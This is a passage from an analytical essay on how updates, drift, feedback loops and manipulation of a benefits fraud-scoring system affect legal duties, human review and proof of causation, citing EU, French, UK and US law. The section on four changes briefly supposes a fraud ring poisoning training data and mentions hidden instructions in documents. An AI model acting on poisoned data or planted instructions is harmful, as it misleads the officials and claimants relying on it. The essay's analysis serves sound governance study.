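In the 2024 text, the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems already in use when those duties begin only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Recital 177 equates a significant change with a substantial modification. That test is hard to apply to an older system, which may never have had a conformity assessment in which a change could have been planned. On a strict reading, any later update that affected compliance would be unplanned, even if the authority had made the same update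 every year.

### When an authority becomes the provider

Lowering the threshold could give the hardship office a provider's legal duties as well as more work for its reviewers. Under Article 25, a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. It also takes them over if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original supplier then stops being the provider of that particular system. It must still supply the information and technical access that the new provider needs, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

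These rules give both deployers and providers a reason to avoid being classed as the provider. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems. They predict that deployers will rewrite a model's prompts instead of training it further, so that they can deny having modified it substantially. Providers may define a product's purpose narrowly, so that an ordinary use by a customer counts as a new purpose and makes the customer the provider. Yew and colleagues had little direct evidence of either tactic because the Act was so new.

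The first tactic looks weak because Article 3(23) applies according to what a change does, with no exception for prompts. The second is more dangerous for a public body. Suppose a supplier sells a summariser "for internal correspondence", and the hardship office uses it to assess applications for money. The office may then have become the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not changed the system's instructions and lacks the staff to carry out a conformity assessment.

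### The French rule on algorithms that revise themselves

French law imposes a duty on the authority itself. From 1978 until 2018, it prohibited public services from making fully automated decisions about individuals, according to *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), a report by France's ombudsman, the Defender of Rights. When Parliament relaxed the ban, a group of senators objected that self-learning algorithms could revise their own rules, so the administration would not know which rules it had applied.

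France's Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel) upheld the relaxation within limits. Its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) allows an algorithm to be the sole basis of an administrative decision only if it applies rules and criteria defined in advance by the data controller, the body responsible for the processing (here, the hardship office). The authority must disclose that it used an algorithm and explain its main features on request. People must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not decide the appeal solely by algorithm. The algorithm may not use sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin.

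French law requires the controller to understand and control the algorithm, including how it changes, well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. The Conseil constitutionnel concluded that an algorithm cannot be the sole basis of a government decision about an individual if it can revise its own rules without the controller's oversight and approval.

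An authority that writes its own software can realistically meet that demand. Lanna (2026), in *France*, reports that French authorities mostly write their own, including for family allowances, income tax and unemployment benefits. The demand is much harder to meet for an office that rents a language model from a firm.

The rule also protects fewer people than it appears to. Staff at the hardship office decide every flagged claim, so no refusal rests on the model alone. The fully automated decisions are the 9,500 payments the office makes each month without review, and recipients rarely appeal those.

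### Four changes at a French hardship office

Suppose the hardship office is in France, its system is high-risk, and the AI Act's duties have begun to apply. The supplier retrains the model every night on the files that staff closed that day, and the system's conformity assessment allows the weight on a recent move to vary between 1.5 and 2.5. One night, retraining lowers the weight from 1.85 to 1.84. The score for claimants with an irregular income and a recent move falls from 0.701 to 0.698, below the 0.7 threshold for a check. If claims arrive as they did in the first month, the office now pays all 500 of these claims without a check, including the 300 that are wrong.

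The new weight is within the documented range, so the change looks exempt. But the exemption also requires the provider to have determined the change in performance, and the office could argue that nobody planned for the model to stop flagging claims. A documented limit on outcomes, such as the minimum share of wrong claims the model must catch, would have made it much clearer than a limit on a weight whether the change was exempt. Ferrario's test fails because the office requires half of its flags to be right, and with no flags there is no share of correct ones to calculate.

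French law forbids the office from basing those payments solely on a model that rewrites its rules overnight without the office's validation. The decision does not specify whether the office can validate the retraining procedure once or must validate every version. The safeguard adds little if an automatic test is enough, but if an official has to approve each version, the supplier will have to retrain much less often.

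Now suppose the supplier replaces the language model that summarises claimants' letters, without telling the office. If the new summaries are as accurate overall as the old ones, this is still the same system under the identity test, even if one claimant's summary no longer mentions her eviction notice. Under the AI Act, the result depends on whether the replacement affected compliance, which the supplier will usually be the first to judge. But if the model's provider makes the change, the supplier may not know about it either. Nannini and colleagues explain that the provider of a model and the provider of a system built on it can be different companies with different duties. The French limit does not directly apply, because a reviewer reads the summary and decides. Yet the office plainly hasn't mastered the evolution of a tool that changed without its knowledge.

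The tests differ most in the payroll case. Ferrario's test treats the unaltered system as a new one, and his later paper argues that a sustained fall in overall performance should trigger a new conformity assessment. The text of Article 3(23) hardly supports this, because nobody has changed the AI system. The supplier still cannot ignore the failure, because the Act's requirements and monitoring duties continue to apply. But repairing the model is a change, and if the supplier had not planned it, the repair could require a new assessment even though the failure did not. French law does not prohibit the unaltered model, since the office defined the rules in advance and can explain every score.

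Finally, suppose the fraud ring poisons the training data with a year of valid claims from people who have just moved. The supplier planned to retrain the model, but not on data that criminals had manipulated. If the weight falls to 1, it leaves the documented range and the change is clearly unplanned. But the ring could stop at 1.8, which is within the range and still lowers the score to 0.69, low enough for its claims to escape review. Article 25 also fits this case badly, because it transfers the provider's duties to any "third party" that makes a substantial modification. Read literally, that could make the fraud ring the provider.

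An official at the office may have tested and approved the poisoned version, as French law seems to require. She could explain to every claimant exactly how the model calculated a score without knowing that fraudsters had chosen one of the numbers.

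## What human reviewers can catch when a system changes

The official who approved the poisoned model had only its parameters and test results to go on. A reviewer who opens a claim has the claimant's payslips and letters, and may notice a mistake that no test revealed. Many rules on government algorithms assume that a person makes the final decision, can notice when the system is wrong, and can therefore answer for the result. On this view, a change in the system's behaviour does not change who is responsible, because someone still checks the case before anyone suffers harm.

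In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts that call for human oversight. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 emphasised officials' discretion to overrule a machine, and seven demanded "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. An authority can give an employee the final decision, but the evidence is mixed on whether people can notice a machine's errors.

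### Wrong scores on a child welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to estimate the risk that a child would end up in care and the risk that someone would report the family again. The tool displayed a score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk of care was high enough, the tool also labelled the investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

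A technical fault then made the tool display the wrong score for some families, because the database returned zeros in place of real figures. Most of these scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared both versions with what staff did. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017 and excluded calls where staff had no choice.

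Staff used the tool but did not follow it blindly. They investigated about 45 per cent of cases both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among families whose correct score made an investigation mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

| What staff saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66 per cent |
| "Mandatory" label, shown by mistake | 57 per cent |
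| Score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60 per cent |
| Score of 11–15, all other cases | About 30 per cent |

Staff were good at noticing scores that were too low. When an investigation should have been mandatory, they opened one about as often whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. Social workers' findings on later visits support these decisions. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the rest.

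Staff were much worse at noticing scores that were too high. Below the top band, they treated families with inflated scores much like families who really had those scores. Even in the top band, they investigated 57 per cent of the families with a mistaken "mandatory" label, though some of those families probably warranted an investigation regardless of the label. The hardship office's shift workers suffer from false alarms, and this evidence suggests that reviewers are less likely to correct that kind of error.

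The study has other limits. The errors were not random, and they were unusually easy to catch. The fault replaced real figures with zeros, so a family with a long history could look like a family with none, but staff could still read that history in the county's records. The "correct" score was only the model's own estimate, and the study could not separate the effect of the records from that of the phone call or of staff experience. Staff had learned to screen calls before the tool arrived, and people hired later might depend on it more.

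Staff corrected one family's score after another while the database kept returning zeros, but they apparently did not notice the fault itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have detected it if the tool had displayed the figures behind each score.

### A better model and worse decisions

Hotline staff could compare the score with what they knew about a family. Reviewers without such knowledge can learn where a model tends to go wrong only from experience, and an update can make that experience misleading.

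Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with a game. Online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could instead ask for the correct answer, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so a player who always accepted its advice would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, players had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares, and accept its advice on everything else.

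Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. For one group, the update only removed errors. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. For another group, the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. Players in the second group did worse than players whose Marvin stayed at 80 per cent, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. After the update, a player who accepted all of Marvin's answers without learning its weaknesses would have gained an average of 1 cent a round.

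Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of disruption with a compatibility score:

C = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

A compatibility score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. The researchers trained models on 200 real cases and then again on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit and deaths in hospital. Every model improved, but compatibility ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40. At the lowest score, the new model was wrong on 60 per cent of the cases the old one had got right. Suppliers can reduce the problem by penalising new errors during training, and the first gains in compatibility reduce accuracy only slightly.

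A reviewer at the hardship office could have the same problem with the language model that summarises documents. Suppose she handles 500 summaries of payslips and 500 of tenancy letters. The old version gets 100 payslips and 5 letters wrong, so she learns to open every payslip and trust the letter summaries. A new version gets 10 payslips and 40 letters wrong. If she keeps checking only the payslips, she will miss 40 errors instead of 5, even though the model's total has fallen from 105 to 50.

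The reviewer would probably take longer to adapt than the players did. They learned after every round whether they had been right, but she may hear about a mistake months later on appeal, or never. Update opacity makes adapting even harder, since she may not know there is a new version.

### Reviewing what a language model writes

Automation bias occurs when people follow automated advice despite evidence that it is wrong. The evidence for it varies considerably by task. In one set of experiments, participants showed no automation bias when a prediction of a teacher's performance contradicted other evidence. In one experiment, they followed a negative prediction more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. A further experiment with civil servants did not find that pattern. By contrast,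 Green cites research on London police officers who judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate.

In the teacher experiments, participants had the contrary evidence in front of them, as the hotline staff did. Language models often help with questions where the reviewer has no such evidence and does not know the answer. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) wrote 770 difficult multiple-choice questions like those people ask caseworkers about benefits. They ran a randomised experiment with caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles. Caseworkers who saw no chatbot suggestions answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly. The researchers varied the accuracy of the suggestions that the others saw.

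People who get half of the answers wrong by themselves can hardly be relied on to catch a chatbot's mistakes, though the chatbot may still help them. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes an evaluation in Los Angeles in which a chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40 per cent, with the largest gains in the most difficult cases. But caseworkers are also least able to recognise a wrong answer in those cases. A chatbot can therefore improve decisions overall while weakening the argument that a human will notice its errors.

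Even the best models still make many mistakes in this field. Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests help with US food benefits, in October with 77 per cent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 75. If these scores are shares of test cases passed, the two models could fail almost the same cases, or one could pass where the other failed in up to 48 per cent of all cases. An office that switched between them would see little change in its overall error rate, but its reviewers might face mostly new errors.

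Reviewers who come to trust one version of a system could also find it harder to catch errors in the next. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more were less accurate when its first answer was wrong, but more accurate when it was right. People more familiar with chatbots were also less accurate when the first answer was wrong. These are correlations among people searching for information, so they are only indirect evidence about officials.

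Language models can also mislead without stating anything false. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that their output can be partly correct, which makes overreliance harder to measure. A summary of a letter may contain only true sentences but leave out an eviction notice. The reviewer will discover the omission only by reading the letter, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

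Agreement between reviewers doesn't guarantee that their decisions are right. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, report from a randomised trial that generative AI may reduce differences between adjudicators. That is fairer to claimants if the shared answer is right, but if an update makes it wrong, reviewers who would once have disagreed now make the same mistake, and managers lose the disagreement that could have warned them.

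### Who gets the blame

Green concludes from such evidence that people generally cannot provide the oversight the rules require. He notes that automation bias persists after training, and that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Officials who overrule algorithms often make matters worse. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, and in some they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk scores.

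De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a child welfare worker can trust a risk score and still have good reason to override it, because the score covers only one of the factors that matter in a case. Green cites the Allegheny study as an exception to his findings.

His second criticism is that an authority can praise an algorithm for outperforming its staff and then blame the same staff for failing to catch its errors. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigators' "sloppy" work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but the chief and the suppliers had chosen to give them such a system.

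*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed human error. Operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but they relied on misleading readings, the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, and managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters.

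The operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, largely escaped blame. Elish explains that they could learn of the malfunction only from patients in pain, and that investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known. A benefits reviewer is easier to blame. She had the claimant's documents, so people can easily say afterwards that she should have noticed the error. An appeal over a UK advance also focuses on her, because it contests only her decision.

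Elish's argument rests on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so it cannot show how often officials take undeserved blame. It also doesn't excuse everyone who works with a machine. A reviewer who had time to read a valid payslip and refused the claim anyway made her own mistake, even if she only received the file because the system had wrongly flagged it.

### What reviewers need

Defenders of human review can reply that many of these failures come from badly organised review. Allegheny's staff had independent information, experience of working without the tool and the authority to depart from it. They dropped 34 per cent of the cases labelled mandatory, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to drop each one. Green accepts that better design can help, such as asking reviewers for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. The UK's benefits department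 goes further and hides the score altogether, but this prevents reviewers from noticing that the scores have changed.

Reviewers' time matters because a change in the system often alters their workload. If the hardship office's staff have 250 hours a month for reviews, they can spend 30 minutes on each of 500 files. After the payroll change, they have 800 files and less than 19 minutes for each. If the office lowers its threshold to 0.25 and sends them 3,000 files, they have five minutes for each. The director decides whether to hire more staff, so she bears more responsibility than the reviewers for errors caused by haste.

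Reviewers also need to be told how an update has changed the system's errors, not just that version 4 has replaced version 3. The woman who trusted summaries of tenancy letters would need to know that errors in those summaries had risen from five to 40.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an authority should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that its form of human oversight works, and obtain public approval. This puts the burden on the people who choose the system. But the evidence about oversight can go out of date as quickly as the evidence about accuracy, because an update that changes which errors the system makes also changes how many of them reviewers catch. An authority would have to test its reviewers again, perhaps by adding files with known errors to their queue after each major update.

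### What one file can show

Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time sees only part of each kind of change.

| Change | What a single file may show | What appears only across many files or versions |
|---|---|---|
| Data drift | A valid payslip from the employer that now pays by the shift | The flagged group has become less risky |
| Feedback loop | An "earlier error" that was only a misdated payslip | The office finds errors mainly among people it chooses to check |
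| Adversarial manipulation | A forged document or a hidden instruction | Hundreds of matching claims, or a poisoned model |
| Update | A summary that contradicts the letter | Which people the new version treats differently |

Reviewers can most easily catch manipulation of a single claim, provided that the model flags the claim and they open the original documents. But a fraud ring designs its claims to avoid review. Even if a reviewer had seen one of Colombia's 45,000 matching poverty interviews, it might have looked ordinary on its own. If drift causes the model to flag an honest shift worker's claim, a reviewer can recognise that he is honest and pay him, but only after he has waited days for the review.

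A month of reviewing may not reveal the change either. Suppose ten reviewers share the hardship office's files equally. Before the payroll change, each receives 50 files a month and finds 30 wrong claims. Afterwards, each receives 80 and finds 31 or 32. A reviewer who counts only the wrong claims will think that little has changed except her workload. She also has to count the correct claims to see that a much smaller share of the flags is justified.

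Feedback loops and the effects of updates are even harder for an individual reviewer to see. A reviewer can correct a harmless "earlier error" on a claimant's record without learning that the claimant's neighbour made the same mistake and nobody recorded it. An updated or poisoned model may stop flagging wrong claims, which looks to the reviewer like a month with few wrong claims.

The office can learn more from its reviewers by recording each time they disagree with the model, along with their reason, the score and the model version. In Allegheny, a regular count of the low-scoring families that staff investigated anyway, with the staff's reasons, might have led someone to the database fault. The office still needs random checks of the claims it pays automatically. Someone above the reviewers has to arrange both the records and the checks, and read the results.

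## Proving which change caused a wrong decision

A claimant who wants to find out why the hardship office refused her depends on the same records that help managers detect a change. Under the usual counterfactual test for legal causation, a drift, loop, manipulation or update caused the decision if she would have received a different outcome without it, with everything else unchanged.

C caused the refusal if: outcome with C = refused, and outcome without C = paid

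One example is a shift worker among the 300 whose claims reviewers wrongly refused after the payroll change. Under the old payroll, she would have scored 0.27 and the office would have paid her without opening her file, so the payroll change caused the refusal. The reviewer also caused it, because a proper reading of her payslip would have led to payment. A refusal can have several causes, and a cause need not be a fault, as her employer did nothing wrong.

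To win an appeal, a claimant only has to show that she was entitled to the money. The cause of the wrong decision matters when the government office wants to find other people with the same problem, or when it disagrees with the system's supplier about who should pay.

### A claim refused in month nine

In month nine, the office refuses a claim from a cleaner who is entitled to a payment. Her income is irregular, she has not moved, and her file records no earlier error. She would have scored 0.27 in the spring, and three things have happened since then.

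In month seven the supplier retrained the model, which raised the weight on irregular income from 2 to 4. In month eight the office replaced its form. The old form asked whether the claimant had moved home, but the new one asks whether anything about her address or household has changed. The cleaner ticks yes because her son has moved in with her, and the system records a recent move. Staff also suspect that a ring is forging payslips in the style of one payroll agency, so managers tell reviewers to refuse any payslip in that style unless the employer confirms it. The cleaner's employer uses that agency and doesn't answer the phone.

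| Version of events | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0.95 | Review, then refusal |
| No retraining | 0.73 | Review, then refusal |
| Old form | 0.73 | Review, then refusal |
| No retraining and old form | 0.27 | Immediate payment |
| No warning about payslips | 0.95 | Review, then probably payment |

Under the test, neither the retraining nor the new form counts as the cause, because either one alone would have sent her claim to review. Yet if neither change had happened, nobody would have opened her file. The supplier, which retrained the model, and the office, which introduced the form, can each blame the other and correctly say that its own change made no difference.

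Legal scholars have a test for such cases, which Richard Wright named NESS. A change counts as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. The retraining, the cleaner's irregular income, the threshold and the warning were together enough for a refusal, but the other three would not have been enough without the retraining. The form passes the same test, so both changes count as causes. This matches most people's intuition, but it does not settle how the office and the supplier should divide the cost.

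The warning passes the simple test, since a reviewer without it would probably have accepted a valid payslip. But the warning was the office's own instruction, and it would have caused the refusal even if the ring did not exist. If the ring does exist, it may also have affected the retraining. Suppose staff had caught a batch of its claims, all reporting irregular incomes, and the supplier had trained the model on them. If training without that batch gives a weight of 2.1 instead of 4, the forged claims account for nearly all of the increase. That still would not prove data poisoning, because a ring that only wanted money could have changed the model without intending to, once its claims were caught and used for training.

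Each explanation depends on a different record:

| Record | What it allows someone to check | What it reveals about the cleaner's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stored input, with the version of the form | Whether her recorded answers are true | The new form turned her son's arrival into a move |
| Model version | Her score before and after retraining | Retraining raised it from 0.73 to 0.95 |
| Threshold | Whether the cut-off moved | It stayed at 0.7, which rules it out |
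| Training data history | What the model would be like without the suspect claims | They account for most of the new weight |
| Reviewer's notes | Why the reviewer refused | The payslip matched the warning |

### What replaying a claim can prove

If the office has kept the spring model's parameters and the cleaner's recorded answers, it can rerun her claim in seconds and prove that the spring model would have given those answers 0.73. But those answers came from the new form, so the rerun doesn't show how she would have scored with the old one. To test that, someone has to find out whether she really moved, perhaps from her tenancy agreement, and then enter the answers she would have given on the old form.

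The office also cannot rerun the reviewer's original decision. It could give the file, without the warning, to ten other reviewers who do not know what happened. If nine would pay, that is good evidence that the warning mattered, but it is evidence about reviewers in general rather than this one. Language models pose a similar problem because they often word their answers differently each time. The office might have to generate 100 summaries with each version and compare how many leave out an important fact. If the office rents the model and the firm has withdrawn the old version, the office cannot make this comparison.

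Rerunning a claim on older versions of the system can miss a feedback loop. The shift worker's file records an earlier error only because staff once opened her claim. Her claim scores 0.73 on every version since the first month, so comparing versions shows no change. To find the loop, the office would have to rerun the claim without the entry, which gives 0.27, and then check its log of past reviews to see why her file had an entry and her neighbour's did not.

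An older version's decision also doesn't show who deserved the money. The spring model would have let through both the cleaner's claim and a fraudster's claim with identical answers, without anyone opening either. A replay's reliability also depends on how accurately the older version is reconstructed, and even a well-funded project can fail at this. Amsterdam could not reproduce its own split between training and test cases.

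### A small shift across thousands of claims

Suppose a new version of the office's language model is slightly more likely to leave evidence out of its summaries. Among 5,000 entitled claimants whose files go to review, wrong refusals rise from 200 to 250. If the update only added errors, it caused 50 of the 250 refusals:

chance that the update caused a given refusal = (new rate − old rate) / new rate = (5% − 4%) / 5% = 20%

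A claimant in a civil court usually has to show that her explanation is more likely than not. The chance that the update caused any one person's refusal is 20 per cent, so all 250 people could lose, although everyone agrees that the update harmed 50 of them. If the rate had risen to 9 per cent, the chance would be 56 per cent, and all 450 people could win, including the 200 whom the office would have refused anyway.

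The calculation also assumes that the update corrected no old errors. If it corrected all 200 and introduced 250 new ones, it caused all 250 refusals. The two rates alone therefore allow anything from a 20 to a 100 per cent chance that the update caused a given refusal. Running both versions on the 250 files would narrow this range considerably, because the update probably did not cause a refusal if the old summary left out the same evidence. Without the old version and the original letters, a claimant cannot make this comparison and has only the average rates.

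### A public dossier and a signed record

Caputo proposes that every US agency that relies on an AI system to make rules or decide cases should keep a "Model and System Dossier". The dossier would be part of the official record that courts examine, and agencies would have to preserve and disclose it like the rest of that record. It would cover the sources of the training data, test results for different groups, plans for detecting drift, the officials who can authorise changes, and anything the supplier refuses to disclose. A change log would list each retraining and each change to the data or its processing, with the reasons.

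If an update significantly changed outcomes, the factors behind them, effects on particular groups or the structure of the model, the agency would have to give notice and explain the expected effect, as well as log the update. Doubling the weight on irregular income would almost certainly require this notice. The cleaner could then learn that the system had been retrained two months before her claim, but not whether the retraining had affected her, because the dossier describes the system and does not contain her answers.

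In Bicakci's design for grant evaluation, each assessment produces a signed record. The agency publishes digital fingerprints of the approved model, scoring guide and instructions in advance, in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. An auditor can compare each record with the log to check that the assessment used the approved versions, and can also tell if someone changed a score afterwards. The human panel records its own decision separately. The originals can't be recovered from their fingerprints, so an agency that wants to replay a case has to keep them too. The record also omits the history of the training data, so it would not help establish whether forged claims had changed the model.

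The hardship office would need parts of both proposals. Storing four parameters for each version costs almost nothing, and 10,000 claims at five megabytes each would take only 50 gigabytes a month. Staff time and keeping old language models in working order would cost more. Bicakci expects secure hardware to slow the model down and advises agencies to measure the delay. Someone independent should also hold the list of approved versions, since an agency that keeps its own list has a conflict of interest. Caputo hopes that agencies can reuse one audit across many decisions. He concedes that if the cost of audits rises in step with the complexity of the systems, the dossier will just add paperwork and his proposal will have failed.

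The privacy objection is harder to answer. To be able to replay any claim, the office would have to keep the payslips and eviction letters from all of its roughly 120,000 claims a year, although few people will ever dispute a decision. European and UK data protection law requires authorities to keep no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it. A large archive also attracts thieves, and a supplier may want to use it to train models.

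The office could delete attachments once the time for an appeal has passed and keep only the answers, the score and the version numbers. Claimants could keep their own letters, and the office could keep fingerprints of the letters to confirm that nobody had altered them. A fingerprint would not hide the answers to the three yes-or-no questions, though, because anyone could calculate the fingerprints of all eight possible combinations and find the match.

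Deleting records early can also harm people. Before Horizon, the accounting system at the centre of its best-known scandal, Britain's Post Office had a program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks. The Labour peer Lord Beamish told the Lords that when he first raised Capture's faults, the Post Office said it had no information about the program (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Campaigners and former users had to piece the details together. In March 2026, the first appeal over a Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it.

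### Who has to prove that the computer was wrong

When records are missing, the outcome of a case can depend on who bears the burden of proof. In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had misused the computer, and that it had either worked properly or had only faults that did not affect the output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission.

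In the same year, the Post Office began prosecuting people who ran its branches on the basis of shortfalls in Horizon's accounts. It relied on the presumption that computers operate correctly, according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 people by 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, an increase from about 8 convictions a year to more than 50. The increase was a strong reason to investigate, but it did not prove that the software was at fault, because better accounts might expose thefts that paper records had hidden. An individual defendant, however, saw only one branch's figures. In December 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls, and an Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

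A defendant can in theory rebut the presumption, but the necessary evidence is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system, according to Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*. Some lawyers reply that the real cause of the scandal was prosecutors' failure to disclose evidence, and that proper disclosure could have prevented it without any change to the presumption. That is plausible where somebody has a record of the faults, but disclosure doesn't help a defendant when nobody kept a record or when software has damaged it. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes a bug in the courts' own IT that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or apparently lost.

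Reform was slow in 2026. A government call for evidence had closed in April 2025. In February the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69. In March she proposed a milder rule, which would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew both proposals. In a speech reproduced on Parallel Parliament, the Conservative peer Lord Arbuthnot said he had the impression that the minister preferred to act through the rules of criminal procedure. He also cited a letter in which the minister wrote that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to pass formal tests.

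The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) records the main objection to a stricter rule, the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. Courts rely on phone records and card payments every day, though the March proposal would have exempted most of these because nobody disputes them. The committee approved draft rules on hearsay from computers for ministers to discuss with peers. Its *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which came into force on 5 October, did not change the part on hearsay. Rules of procedure may not be able to change the presumption about computers anyway, because it is a common-law rule. In the committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), members agreed that such rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is also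 a matter for the common law.

Even section 69 would have done little for someone like the cleaner, because the computer worked properly. It multiplied the right weights by the recorded answers and arrived at 0.95. Drift, feedback loops and most updates do not involve a malfunction, so a test of whether the machine was working can miss all of them. Proposed US Rule 707, published by US Courts (2025), addresses this problem more directly. It would hold machine output offered without an expert witness to the standard for expert testimony, which requires a reliable method reliably applied to the facts. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules postponed the proposal for further study in May, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026). Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, would go further and make prosecutors and developers prove that their software is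 reliable.

Benefit appeals are less adversarial than criminal trials. In *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, described the handling of benefit claims as a cooperative investigation. Claimants supply the facts they know, and the department has to trace the information available only to itself. On that reasoning, the cleaner should have to prove her income and address, while the office should have to produce the model version, the old form and the warning. If it has overwritten the old parameters, the gap should not count against her. Caputo's proposal is less generous. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had passed a proper audit, and a claimant would have to identify a specific flaw. A large company could pay someone to look for one. A person who has applied for help with the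 rent could not. (EU law on defective products has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions, but they concern suppliers.)

### Would disclosure help people cheat?

Authorities often reply that they cannot disclose such details because fraudsters would use them. DWP gives this reason for withholding information about its models. Critics answer that people cannot challenge a system they cannot see. In the Lords debate in March, the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could contest an error without proper access to the system that made it (Parallel Parliament).

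Colombia's poverty score and the Kenyan phone experiment give the authorities some support. Both cases involved the exact formula and facts that people could change or misreport. Other details are much less useful to a cheat:

| Detail | Value to someone who wants to cheat | Value to a claimant who wants to prove the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights and threshold | High if the facts are easy to fake | High, because a replay needs them |
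| Phrases that a filter looks for | High | Low, unless the office accuses her of hiding text |
| Dates and reasons for updates | Low | High, because they identify the versions to compare |
| Error rates by group | Low | Moderate, as evidence of a wider problem |
| Total number of referrals | Low | Moderate, as a check on the error rates |
| Her own recorded answers | Low, because she supplied the facts | High, because they may be wrong |

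By this measure, DWP has a weak case for refusing to give the number of referrals. A fraudster could learn the average chance of a check from it, but not which requests the model selects. The public needs the number to work out how many honest people the model delays. DWP has a better case for not publishing the exact features and weights, because even facts that nobody can change, such as age, could help a fraud ring that buys stolen identities and can choose among them.

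Secrecy also protects a simple model less than officials may think. The hardship office's model distinguishes only eight kinds of claimant, so a fraud ring could file one claim of each kind and note which ones the office paid at once and which led to a request for documents. Random checks would make the results less reliable, but the ring could correct for that by filing a few more claims. An honest claimant applies once and learns almost nothing about the model, so in this case secrecy hampers her more than the ring.

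The Dutch government went further than DWP by withholding a model from the judges as well. SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined data from different public bodies to flag people for possible benefit or tax fraud. The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Without the risk model, or other safeguards to make up for its absence, the court could not establish that the intrusion was proportionate or that the state had dealt with the risk of discrimination. The judgment did not require authorities to publish every indicator. But because a court can read the information in confidence, the risk of helping fraudsters is a poor reason to withhold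 it from judges.

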